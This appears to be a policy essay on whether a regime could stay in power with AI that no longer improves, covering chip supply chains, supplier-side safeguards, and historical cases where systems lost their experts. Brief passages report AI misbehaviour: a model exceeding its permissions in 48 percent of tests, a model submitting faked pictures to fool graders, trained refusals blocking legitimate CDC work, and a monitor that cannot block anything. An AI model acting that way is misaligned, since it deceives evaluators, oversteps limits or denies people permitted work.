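In a modern chip factory, people rarely carry wafers. Vehicles on ceiling tracks move them between machines in sealed boxes, and software routes each box. Staff spend most of their time installing and repairing equipment, tuning the process and tracing defects. So most of the routine physical work, which robots do best, is already automated, and the remaining jobs require judgement, dexterity or both.

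Chip design is easier to automate because it happens on computers. Software has placed and connected transistors for decades. Google has used AI since 2020 to arrange the large blocks on several generations of its AI chips. In 2025, one of its AI agents proposed a small simplification to an arithmetic circuit, which its engineers adopted. Engineers still decide what a chip should do and check the design before production. An error they miss can waste months and many millions of dollars. AI probably does a larger share of design work in late 2026, because coding agents have improved a great deal since 2025 and writing circuit descriptions resembles programming.

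If AI automates chip design well before manufacturing, a regime could replace its own chip designers and still need TSMC to make the chips.

It is hard to say how automated the whole supply chain is. In their debate, Cotra and Lee both wanted better information, and Cotra proposed a research project to map what humans and robots each do at TSMC, in power plants and in the rest of the chain. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. By the earlier estimate, a regime running a frozen 10-gigawatt fleet would need at most about 10,300, not counting grid staff. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Cotra's includes the people who mine materials and make the machines that make other machines. But the ratio of more than a thousand to one gives a rough idea of how much less human labour a regime needs, at least for some years, if it gives up on new hardware.

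### AI that needs no suppliers

Suppliers could not stop self-sufficient AI by refusing to sell to it. Cotra defines such AI as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, robots, factories and power plants that support them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition depends on what people have built and put to use, so an AI able to run power plants might still not meet it if humans were running all the plants when they died.

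The AI would have to start with repairs, because power lines, buildings and chips wear out. It might then make its software more efficient so that it could run more copies of itself on the same chips. Cotra expects such gains to run out eventually. After that, the AI would have to mine quartz, make wafers, print chips, construct buildings and find new sources of power.

In early 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee put the chance of it existing within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median forecast was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

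Tacit knowledge is one of their main disagreements. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves behind all the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem. An AI that had read every textbook would face the same difficulty.

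Cotra replies that AI companies may already have trained their systems on this knowledge by then, because automating skilled technicians' work is profitable. Or AI may become so good at learning that it can work out what it needs by reading and by trial and error, doing the job badly at first.

Lee was not sure that the profit would be so large, because a factory without staff would save thousands of salaries but might not make chips much faster. Clara Collier, who was interviewing them, pointed out that a shortage of trained people holds back attempts to build chip factories in the United States. Cotra agreed that the gain would come mainly from having more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee accepted that more factories would be profitable, but he suspected that the shortage was of experts' unwritten knowledge, which would also be the hardest part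 to automate.

Cotra's first reply is plausible for a company that works with TSMC, but much less plausible for a regime that TSMC has refused to serve. Somebody has to record technicians' work to train an AI on their knowledge, and the technicians and their employer have to allow it. Under the second reply, the AI would learn by trial and error without their help, but this is slow when a wafer takes three months to finish. A factory can run many trials at once and measure wafers along the way, so feedback need not take the full three months, but it would still come far more slowly than for an AI learning to write code.

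They also disagree about robots. Cotra thinks that today's humanoid robots are held back more by their intelligence than by their bodies, so better AI could quickly make them useful. Lee points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements, and to the cost of maintaining robots. He compares them to Starship's delivery robots, which already seemed to work well on a university campus six years before the debate but are still not everywhere. Lee expects that producing and deploying at least 100 million robots will take 10 to 20 years, even after someone builds one that can do what a person can. Cotra expects the AI industry to adopt new abilities within a couple of years, because it is lightly regulated and keen on automation.

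Cotra's forecast also allows for a different route, in which extremely capable AI directs laboratory research and invents tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee thinks this could take decades. If it happened soon, the difficulty of making chips with today's methods would matter much less.

The evidence from 2026 does not settle the question. AI has advanced very quickly at software and research, which fits Cotra's view of how fast it is improving. But robots in data centres still struggle with cables, and data centres are much simpler than chip factories. Lee's caution therefore seems better founded for the physical work, at least for the next several years.

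A regime could stop depending on foreign chipmakers before AI is completely self-sufficient if AI could teach the regime's workers to run a chip factory. Cotra and Lee both expect people guided by AI to be able to do this well before robots can. So even if Lee's forecast is right, chipmakers may not keep their leverage for 50 years.

### Safeguards on the supplier's side

Governments sometimes buy AI from several independent providers so that no single company can coerce them or corrupt all their systems at once. This protects against a company head who wants to seize power, because a secret loyalty in one company's models would not affect the others. But it also makes one company's refusal less effective. When Anthropic objected to two uses of Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

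As with individual engineers, the effect of having several providers depends on whether they can replace one another. If they all supply the same thing, the customer is protected, because the service stops only if all of them refuse. If the model, the chips and the network come from separate providers, any one of them can stop the service, which protects everyone else.

Providers may also be less independent than they look. Anthropic competes with SpaceX's Grok models but runs Claude partly on SpaceX's computers, and nearly all the leading AI companies use chips made by TSMC. That dependence on TSMC gives it, and any government that can give it orders, more leverage than any single AI company has.

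Another proposal is to enforce the terms of use through technical controls instead of relying on a contract. There may be little enforcement at present. For example, the Pentagon's copy of Claude has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

A supplier has the most control if it keeps the model on its own computers, where it can watch for forbidden uses and cut off a customer. Military customers fear this arrangement most, and a government that worries about losing its AI in the middle of a war will want its own copy.

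The supplier can also train the model to refuse certain requests, and the refusals remain when the weights are copied elsewhere. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. This was an accident, but it shows that trained refusals can hinder a government agency, even in legitimate work, and that the agency may need the supplier's help to remove them. A regime with the weights and its own training engineers would depend less on that help.

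Some researchers have proposed building chips that stop working unless an outside body regularly renews their licences. If licences lasted 30 days and were not renewed, a freezing regime would lose its chips within a month instead of after years. But the chips already installed were not designed for this, and replacing them would take years. A mistake by the licensing body, or an attack on it, could also shut down hospitals and banks along with the regime.

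All of these safeguards depend on who controls the supplier. The US government used Anthropic's control over its hosted models to cut off foreign customers in a single evening, and it threatened to force the company to drop its limits on military use. An illegitimate regime could use a domestic supplier's controls against its opponents and rivals. Such a regime would find it harder to coerce suppliers and licensing bodies in other countries, though their own governments may use them for purposes unrelated to preventing tyranny.

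Some people object to giving suppliers this power at all. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the attorney Joel Thayer argues that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He wants officials who answer to voters to make such decisions. In the appeals court, however, Judge Henderson warned that if the government can treat openly stated limits on use as a security threat, the next supplier will have to accept its demands or risk the same label.

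Both concerns are reasonable but hard to address together, because a chip or a model cannot detect whether the government using it is legitimate. A court or an international body could decide when a supplier may cut a government off, which would leave less to one company's judgement. But a ruling would take time, and a regime might already control the courts.

Rules about notice involve a similar trade-off. The Next Web observed that Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who decide to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off. Longer compulsory notice would help ordinary businesses in that position, but it would also give a regime more time to find a replacement. A regime that needed 180 days to change suppliers would lose no service if the law guaranteed it 180 days' notice.

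## What happened when other systems lost their experts?

No regime has yet had to run its AI after a mass walkout by engineers. But other complicated systems have lost most of their experts or suppliers, and enough figures survive to tell how long those systems kept working and what their owners could no longer improve. In most cases, running the system was easier than developing it. However, Venezuela's oil industry needed continued development just to keep running, and in Iran a strike helped bring down a government within months.

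### American air traffic control

On 3 August 1981, about 11,400 of the 17,272 US air traffic controllers went on strike, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board. President Reagan fired those who did not return. The number of fully qualified controllers fell from 13,205 to about 3,400, according to *Aviation Safety* (1986), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

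Time counted 3,000 supervisors, 5,000 non-strikers and 900 military controllers filling in for the strikers, while *More Than a Labor Dispute*, a journal article on the strike, puts the number of non-strikers at 2,000. By either count, the replacement workforce was between a third and half the size of the old one.

Within weeks, the air traffic control system could handle 75 to 83 percent of the airlines' normal schedule. This was possible partly because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the controllers' employer, reduced the work by limiting the number of flights and dividing the airspace into 558 blocks instead of 721. The safety board found that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedures in order to keep aircraft flying.

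A year later, the FAA was still easing the limits as it trained recruits. By the first half of 1985, traffic at 74 major facilities had fully recovered, to 7 percent above its level before the strike, but the FAA had only 63 percent as many fully qualified controllers. Staff worked 908,000 hours of overtime that year, compared with 377,000 in the last full year before the strike, and some trainees were learning from other trainees. In January 1982, the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body, had judged the system as safe as it was before the strike, but by 1986 it no longer did.

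New controllers had needed four to five years to qualify. The FAA roughly halved that by waiving some rules, but only about half of its recruits got through the training. Rehiring strikers would have been quicker, but GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986) found that 85 percent of facility managers and 60 percent of controllers, many of whom had their jobs because of the dismissals, opposed taking any of them back.

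Effects a decade or more later are harder to separate from those of other causes. The Public's Radio traces today's shortage of controllers to the 1981 firings, while the National Academies' *Actions from Federal Government Needed to Alleviate Air Traffic Controller Staffing Shortages* (2025) attributes it to later limits on hiring and poor distribution of staff. The second explanation seems stronger, since the FAA has had more than forty years to hire replacements.

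The air traffic controllers' strike is poor evidence about how losing experts affects the development of new systems, because the strikers directed aircraft rather than designing computers. In 1986, GAO did not expect the FAA's first major labour-saving computers before the early 1990s, but the strikers' absence was probably not the reason for the wait.

### Venezuela's oil company

In December 2002, nearly half of the workers at PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, joined a 63-day strike intended to force President Hugo Chávez from power. The government then dismissed about 40 percent of the company's roughly 40,000 employees, according to GAO's *Energy Security* (2006). Inter Press Service counted 18,000 dismissals out of 39,000 employees. The company lost 75 percent of its engineers, 70 percent of its research scientists and 50 percent of its refinery workers, the Los Angeles Times reported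 three years later in *Venezuela's Oil Workers Moving On*.

Chávez replaced them with loyalists who often lacked the necessary expertise, according to Business Recorder. The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles* describes retired workers who also came back and struggled with unfamiliar computer systems. Some industry experts told the American auditors that PDVSA could not issue invoices for contractors' services.

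Venezuela produced about 3.2 million barrels of oil a day before the strike and 25,000 on the worst days of December. In the first week of February, as the strike ended, output was back to 1.2 million, according to an International Energy Agency estimate in the Southeast Missourian (2003). By March, independent analysts put it at about 2 million, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. It levelled off at around 2.6 million within about a year. Most outside experts did not believe the government's claim that production had recovered almost completely.

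In 2015, more than a decade after the dismissals, Venezuela's oil output was again about 2.6 million barrels a day, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy (2015). By December 2017 it had fallen to 1.63 million. *The Collapse of the Venezuelan Oil Industry and Its Global Consequences* (Monaldi, 2018) attributes this decline to debt, low investment and the fall in oil prices as well as the dismissals.

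The best evidence that the missing experts mattered is that output fell in the oil fields PDVSA ran but rose in those run by foreign companies. Between 2001 and 2005, PDVSA's output fell from 2.4 to 1.5 million barrels a day, or about 11 percent a year, while the foreign companies' output rose from 0.7 to 1.1 million. Both groups worked under the same government and sold oil at the same world prices. Equipment does not seem to explain the difference either, because Venezuela had 60 drilling rigs at work in 2005, almost as many as the 66 in 2001.

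But the comparison is hard to interpret because PDVSA had been neglecting maintenance since the early 1990s, long before it lost its engineers. The shutdown also damaged many wells, which filled with sand when the pressure dropped. One analyst estimated that this permanently reduced Venezuela's output by 400,000 barrels a day. If so, the damage would account for most of the fall in national output between 2001 and 2005, and the loss of expertise would account for much less.

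Oil companies also have to keep drilling just to maintain output, because wells yield less as they empty. In The World's *Understaffed and overextended* (2018), Monaldi estimated that Venezuela needed to invest about $8 billion a year to keep output level and was investing perhaps half that.

Research suffered more than production. PDVSA's research centre lost close to 80 percent of its scientific and technical staff, according to *Desarrollos sociotécnicos actuales en PDVSA-INTEVEP* (López, Vessuri and Canino). Nearly everyone who had studied heavy crude, the thick oil that makes up about half of Venezuela's reserves, left the country, and a dozen of them joined one Canadian university. But production of the heaviest oil kept rising until 2016, and foreign companies ran some of the largest projects. Chávez could use other companies' expertise after dismissing his own researchers, but this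 made him dependent on those companies.

### Iran's American fighter jets

Iran bought 79 F-14s from the United States in the 1970s, with ten years of spare parts, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). After the 1979 revolution, the American technicians went home and the US government banned the sale of parts. Many Iranian technicians left too, and the new government jailed or killed some of those who stayed, according to airmen interviewed for Air & Space Magazine's *Persian Cats*. There is no reliable figure for the share of maintenance staff who left.

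The replacements were mostly the old experts. When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, the Iranian government released imprisoned airmen and brought back pilots it had purged, some of whom trained new pilots, but it still did not trust them. A 1984 CIA report cited by The Space Review described political advisers at air bases and officials who bribed key officers with consumer goods.

No figures are available for the first weeks, but the jets were flying again by the start of the war, about a year and a half after the revolution. Iran kept 20 to 30 in working order during the war by taking parts from the others. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2015) reports that Iran flew 25 over Tehran in 1985 to show that it could. At least 12 could still fly by 2015, and about ten by early 2026.

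Iran's working F-14 fleet shrank by about two-thirds in the first six years and then by only about 2 percent a year for the next four decades. The decline slowed partly because early combat losses and the stripping of aircraft for parts had left a small fleet with a large stock of spares. Smuggling also helped keep the planes flying. American investigators arrested eight people in 1985 over parts allegedly stolen from an aircraft carrier, and the Pentagon later shredded its own retired F-14s to keep their components away from Iran.

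Iranian engineers learned to copy simple F-14 parts such as brakes and tyres but could not copy the more sophisticated electronics, according to Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why*. Iran used up nearly all the jets' long-range missiles in its war with Iraq and had to adapt a ground-launched missile. A retired American officer who had flown in F-14s told NPR that an F-14 "would have no chance" against modern fighters. The effort to make parts did help Iran's missile and drone programmes, so losing its supplier pushed Iran's engineers towards other weapons but did not stop them developing new ones.

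### Russian airlines

Russian airlines kept most of their staff after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 but lost their suppliers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Russia had 1,290 civilian aircraft at the time, and the 70 percent that were foreign-made carried 95 percent of its air traffic. Boeing and Airbus stopped delivering parts. Leasing companies recovered 77 of their jets, and Russia re-registered the rest as its own.

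The airlines found other sources of parts and repairs. *Russian airlines are flying high despite sanctions* (Philip, 2023) reported a year into the war that they took parts from older aircraft. They also bought Boeing and Airbus parts through intermediaries in countries such as China, India and Turkey, according to JBizNews' *Russia's Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions*, and had landing gear repaired in Iran.

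Some experts had expected Russian commercial aviation to collapse within two weeks. Nine months later, DW's *Sanctions* (2022) found the airlines still flying. AeroTime's *Russian airlines weakened by sanctions operate with 19% of fleets grounded* reported that after more than four years, they had grounded about 19 percent of their aircraft. Passenger numbers fell in 2025 as the fleet shrank, according to Russian Life's *Turbulence (and Cannibalization) for Russian Airlines* (2026), though JBizNews said they were close to pre-war levels in many cases.

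Some airlines have a much larger share of their aircraft out of use than the average. Azur Air, the largest charter operator, had only six of its 23 aircraft cleared to fly in July 2026, according to CargoForwarder Global's *Russia keeps grounding aircraft* (2026). Airlines outside the state-owned group together had 29 percent of their aircraft out of use.

Russia's newest jets have been among the hardest to keep flying. *Sanctions work*, from Euromaidan Press, cites a count by the newspaper Kommersant in which 34 of the country's 66 Airbus A320neos and A321neos were out of service. Their efficient engines need frequent servicing that Russian companies cannot provide. Similarly, a dense, liquid-cooled rack of AI hardware might be harder to maintain without its manufacturer than an older, air-cooled one.

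The remaining flights may also be less safe. Russian aircraft had 11 engine failures in the seven weeks to 20 January 2025, more than double the number in the previous two months, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's airlines face growing crisis as sanctions strangle aircraft maintenance*. Those numbers alone are too small to establish a trend.

The government announced plans to make its own replacements for Western aircraft and parts but has not yet managed to do so. Meanwhile, the airlines have brought old aircraft back into service.

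### Twitter

Of these cases, Twitter is the closest to an AI service because it runs on data centres and relies on on-call engineers. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it cut more than 3,700 jobs, about half of the total, according to *Twitter users report broad outage in latest service problem* (Thomson, 2023). By early 2023, its staff had shrunk from 7,500 to under 2,000, according to Techdirt (2023). Platformer's *How a single engineer brought down Twitter on Monday* reported that fewer than 550 of them were full-time engineers.

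Mostly, the people who remained took over the work. Engineers told KQED that learning to be on call for some of the services took six months, and one said "everything could break".

Twitter kept working at first after it cut its staff. It had about 500,000 servers running thousands of services, and a commentator in Semafor explained that many of these could fail without taking down the site. For example, people who logged in with a second security code could not get back in for at least a day, but others could still use the site. Outages became more frequent over the following months, with at least four widespread ones in February 2023 compared with nine in all of 2022, which is more than five times the monthly rate. A year after the cuts, the site, by then called X, was still running and adding features. Less than a decade has passed since the cuts, so their effects over that length of time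 are not yet known.

Two of the outages began when someone changed the system. According to Fortune (2023), an engineer accidentally deleted files for a service that limits how many tweets people can send on 8 February, and the team that would have fixed the problem had left in November. A month later, a faulty configuration change caused another outage, on a project with only one reliability engineer.

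During the February outage, Musk told employees to pause work on new features and concentrate on stability. Twitter briefly froze development because it had too few people to run the service, which supports the argument that a frozen system needs fewer engineers. But Twitter later resumed development with a much smaller workforce, which counts against the idea that development depends on keeping most of the old staff. The cuts also included many people who did not run or develop the service, so losing three-quarters of the staff did not necessarily mean losing three-quarters of the expertise.

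### The Iranian oil strike

In autumn 1978, 37,000 Iranian oil workers, only about 1 percent of the country's workforce, went on strike during mass protests against the Shah. Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent* reported that production quickly fell from 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, costing the government about $60 million a day. Resources for the Future reports a larger drop, from 5.8 million to 1.1 million in November.

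The government had no adequate replacements. Foreign experts might have kept some of the fields going, but the strikers demanded their expulsion, and contractors were already flying them out for fear of violence, according to Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. Even if the strike ended, oil companies expected full production to take five to six weeks to restore.

More than half of the workers in this first strike had gone back by 13 November, according to UPI's *Iran strikers seize building* (1978). But in December, just as the state oil company began restoring normal production, a new slowdown cut output by 2 million barrels a day, The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported. By the end of the month the strike was almost total, and diplomats thought it had left the Shah little choice but to make political concessions. The Shah left Iran in January 1979, and the government fell in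 February.

Strikers in Venezuela cut production even further, yet Chávez survived. One difference was that they were less united than the strikers in Iran. About half of PDVSA's workers did not join the strike, and they could begin restoring production. Iran's strikers had a leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, whom most of the opposition accepted. At his urging, they refused even to produce enough oil for the country's daily needs, according to Time's *Iran*.

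The Shah was also losing support elsewhere. Iran Air's 11,000 employees walked out, grounding all its flights, and crowds kept returning to the streets even after soldiers had fired on them. Chávez, by contrast, still had the army and many voters behind him. Iran's oil workers did serious harm before anyone could replace them, but the government they brought down was already close to falling, and it is much less clear that they could have done so alone.

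The new government also had trouble running the oil fields. Spare parts were scarce, foreign technicians were gone, and workers reportedly stripped some facilities to keep others going, according to MERIP (1980). By spring 1980, output had fallen to at most 2 million barrels a day, about a third of its level before the strike. Managers were considering talks with foreign technicians, which suggests they could not easily do without them. The government still survived, even though output was not much higher than the level that had helped bring down the Shah. Because war with Iraq began that September, figures from later in the decade are a poor guide to the effect of losing experts.

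### How well the cases fit AI

The table compares output with its level before each loss.

| Case | What was lost | First weeks | About a year later | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air traffic control | 66% of controllers | 75–83% of scheduled flights | Limits still in force | 107% of traffic after four years |
| Venezuelan oil | 40–50% of staff | 38% of output | About 80% | About 80% after 12 years, 51% after 15 |
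| Iran's F-14s | US technicians and official supply of parts | Unknown | Flying again within about 18 months | 32% of the jets after six years, 13% after 47 |
| Russian airlines | Official supply of aircraft, parts and servicing | Still flying | Still flying | 81% of aircraft in use after four years |
| Twitter | About 73% of staff | Online, with faults | Online | Online after four years |
| Iranian oil | 37,000 strikers | 19–25% of output | At most about a third | Obscured by war |

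The cases of Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, and Iran's air force best support the view that development suffers more than operation. PDVSA recovered to about 80 percent of its output without most of its researchers, and Iran kept flying a jet whose electronics it could not copy. The Russian case fits too, but less neatly, because the airlines had never designed the Western aircraft they flew. They lost access to a development workforce employed by foreign companies, as a regime that buys its chips abroad would.

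Venezuela is the strongest evidence against the view that freezing is easy, since its wells declined even when nobody wanted to produce more. Russia's A320neos suggest that sophisticated equipment may stop working within a few years of losing its manufacturer's support. Iran kept the F-14 in service for more than four decades, but only by giving up most of the fleet early. A regime that needed 60 percent of its chips could not have withstood losses on that scale.

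Existing AI is in some ways easier to keep running unchanged than an oil field or a fleet of jets. Model weights do not run out, and a server can usually restart after a shutdown, whereas a neglected well may fill with sand. A data centre also has thousands of nearly identical machines, so its crew has far more sources of spare parts than Iran's mechanics had with 79 jets. And a regime can keep using a suspect chip until it fails, whereas an airline has to ground an aircraft whose engine might fail in flight.

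In other ways AI is more fragile. Mechanics can keep an aircraft flying for decades by overhauling it, but nobody has yet run today's AI chips for ten years. The chips are also harder to copy than brakes and tyres. A shortage of air traffic controllers delays flights, but managers can see it coming and reduce the schedule. A bad software change can stop a whole AI service within minutes, whereas faults at Twitter often stayed in one part of the service.

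The organisations that kept going also had substitutes ready. The FAA had supervisors and military controllers who already knew how to direct aircraft, Chávez had foreign oil companies, and Russian airlines had a worldwide trade in used parts. Few armies have people who have run large AI clusters, so a regime might find fewer experienced replacements. But AI guidance could shorten the training of new staff, which took six months for some of Twitter's on-call work.

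The choice of cases probably makes survival look easier than it is. Governments often confront their workers only when they have prepared for a strike. The FAA, for example, had a contingency plan before the controllers walked out. Other governments may have given in because they had no such plan, and where no strike happened, there are no output figures to study. Small organisations that collapsed after losing a key expert are also studied less than a national oil company.

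Predictions of sudden collapse have a poor record too. Experts predicted that Russian aviation would last only two weeks, and Twitter's departing engineers feared that everything would break. Experts know how a system can fail, but they may underestimate how much failure its owner will tolerate.

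## Can AI that no longer improves keep a regime in power?

A regime could stay in power with AI that no longer improves if that AI could already do the work of ruling when it stopped improving, and if nobody with better AI was able and willing to bring the regime down. Ten years later, the regime's models would still do the same work, while other people's models would do much more. Similarly, Iran kept some of its F-14s flying for more than four decades, but by then they would have had no chance against modern fighters.

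### What the AI must already be able to do

A ruler has to watch the population, run the ministries and use force. If the AI no longer improves, the share of this work it can do stays fixed, and people have to do the rest for as long as the regime lasts.

Of the tasks that help keep a regime in power, surveillance suits today's AI best. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour needed for large-scale surveillance. If 50 million people each wrote and said 10,000 words a day, the secret police would have 500 billion words to read daily. Fewer than 600 chips could do this if each read 10,000 words a second. But somebody would still have to act on the results. If the AI wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, it would raise 50,000 false alarms, and the regime would need 5,000 officers to check them at ten a day each. A better model might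 reduce that number, but a regime whose AI no longer improves would not get one.

AI is less ready to run ministries. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real projects that freelancers were paid to do, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. The projects include architecture, video and data analysis, so the score is only a rough guide to government work. Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) calls the same model "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. That definition leaves out dealing with other people, which takes up much of the day in a tax office or a court.

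Physical force is the hardest part of keeping a regime in power to automate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical dictator whose army and police are completely loyal drones and robots. Armed drones already exist, but they can't search a house or guard a prison, and robots in late 2026 still struggle to plug in a cable.

A regime that froze its AI at today's level would therefore gain little. Suppose it has 200,000 officials and 300,000 soldiers and police, and AI takes over 40 percent of the officials' work and 10 percent of the soldiers' and police's work. The regime can do without its AI researchers, but it still needs 390,000 other people, and Sharp's original argument about refusal applies to all of them. If it waited until AI could do 90 percent of both groups' work, it would need only 50,000. The regime therefore has a reason to delay freezing its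 AI and to keep depending on researchers in the meantime.

The regime could also misjudge when its AI was ready. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the Remote Labor Index, tried replacing the index's human judges with AI. The AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover the fakery only by opening the model. A ruler who relied on such judges might freeze the AI too early and find out only after the researchers had gone.

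### How quickly frozen AI falls behind

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent by July 2026, with Claude Fable 5, and 41.3 percent in November. If a regime had frozen its AI in October 2025, with the best agent then available, that agent would have completed about a sixteenth as many projects as the newest one 13 months later. Even a regime that froze its AI in July 2026 would have fallen to two-fifths of the leading score within four months.

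Part of this progress came from larger budgets and the way the agents were set up, rather than from better models. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models tested in July. The July agents also worked in a loop in which a second agent played a demanding client and sent back poor work, and the Center for AI Safety thought this made extra spending more useful. A regime whose AI no longer improves could copy the loop without training anything.

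ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, shows how much the software around a model can affect its performance. The best models scored under 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one that let it keep its earlier reasoning from one request to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 percent in November, again on an adapted setup. An AI can therefore become somewhat more capable even after its weights are frozen. A regime's coding agents could keep improving the software around an old model for some time, though these gains would probably run out well before rivals stopped training new models.

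The cost of reaching a given test score is also falling, by about 13-fold a year according to Epoch AI's estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds up the gains from larger training runs, more efficient algorithms and better methods after training, and finds that models have been improving as if developers trained them with 30 times more computing each year. The table extends both trends.

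| Years after the freeze | Rival's cost for AI work that cost $10 billion at the freeze | Effective training computing of rivals' best models, compared with the frozen one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $770 million | 30 times |
| 2 | $59 million | 900 times |
| 3 | $4.6 million | 27,000 times |

Neither trend is likely to continue at this rate for long, and the regime has already paid for its own chips. But if the first trend lasted even two years, a small state or a well-funded group of exiles could afford as much AI work as the whole regime could when its AI stopped improving.

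A model that no longer improves also keeps its faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models given a hard or impossible task would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A regime that could not replace the older model would have to build controls around that behaviour or put up with it.

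All these comparisons are between the regime's AI and other people's. If the regime's AI can process tax returns in 2026, it can process the same returns in 2036. The danger comes from people who would use better AI against the regime, and those inside the country are in a much weaker position than those abroad.

### Opponents at home

Domestic opponents can study a system that never changes. Suppose they try 50 ways of avoiding surveillance each year, such as new code words or new routes for money, and each has a 3 percent chance of working. They would have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one that works within a year. A company would retrain its model once it noticed the problem, but a regime whose AI is frozen has to rely on extra rules, human analysts or informers. These may be enough, since neighbours can still report a dissident who has fooled the model.

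Opponents could also use newer AI. The regime can ban it, block foreign services and inspect data centres, but a downloaded model is only a file, and small models run on an ordinary laptop. Faisal notes that all the winning systems in the 2026 ARC Prize contest are open source and can run offline. The best of them scored 91.25 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, compared with 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner. A ban would therefore keep better AI away from most people but probably not from determined ones. It would also keep it away from the country's businesses, whose taxes pay for the police.

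*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents can move across borders and will not confess under torture or threats, and because AI will leave many citizens unemployed and angry. The point about borders is stronger against a regime whose AI has stopped improving, since agents based abroad would keep getting better. The point about jobs is weaker, since AI that does not improve stops replacing workers, though people who keep their jobs can still strike.

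*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have had to meet basic human needs because they relied on human labour, and that those that failed eventually collapsed. A state that drew its taxes mainly from AI profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted. A regime whose AI stopped improving before that point would still have to feed and pay its population, and could still fall for the same reasons other regimes have.

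Better AI also can't do much to keep dissidents out of prison. With the newest model, they might write better leaflets, hide their messages and plan more cleverly, but the regime would still have the guns, the cameras and the power to arrest them. If the regime's AI could already do the work of ruling when it stopped improving, domestic opponents alone would probably need many years to bring the regime down.

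### Attackers and old software

Foreign opponents can use hacking to act inside the country without sending anyone. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic restricted because of its hacking skills. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the evidence was unclear on whether the model was better at finding new ones.

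Attackers who can exploit only known flaws can still break into a system that nobody updates. When a software company publishes a fix, they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who has not installed the fix. A regime with frozen AI could still apply security patches, but it would have to write its own if its suppliers had cut it off.

Suppose other people find and publish 200 serious flaws a year in the software the regime uses. If its AI fixes 95 percent of them in time, ten stay open. If attackers have a 10 percent chance of getting in through each, the regime has about a 65 percent chance of at least one break-in that year. If the AI fixes 99 percent, only two stay open and the chance falls to 19 percent. Fixing the last few flaws therefore reduces the risk greatly, but those are the flaws an old model is most likely to miss.

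Code that nobody changes contains a limited number of flaws, so each good repair leaves fewer to find. The regime's frozen system would slowly become safer if its attackers never improved. But the attackers' models do improve, and they find flaws that the regime's own model cannot.

The regime could also disconnect its most important machines from the internet. This would be fairly easy for the computers that hold its weights and backups. Surveillance systems are harder to isolate because they have to take in data from millions of phones and cameras, and each connection is a possible way in.

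AI companies partly determine who the attackers are. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, to everyone, and gives organisations that apply and pass its checks access to Mythos 5.2, the same model with less strict safeguards. Dissidents would probably not get that access, and neither would a sanctioned regime that wanted to repair its own software. The most capable attackers would be foreign states. A break-in alone would rarely topple the regime, since the regime could restore its models from backups, but one that shut down surveillance for a week during mass protests might.

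### Rival states

If a regime's AI stops improving, rivals can overtake it without attacking. If better AI let their economies grow by 10 percent a year while the regime's grew by 2 percent, they would double in size relative to it in about nine years and could outspend it on weapons. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist replacing people with AI to lose out eventually to those who don't. Their argument should also hold for states that replace people with AI but stop improving it.

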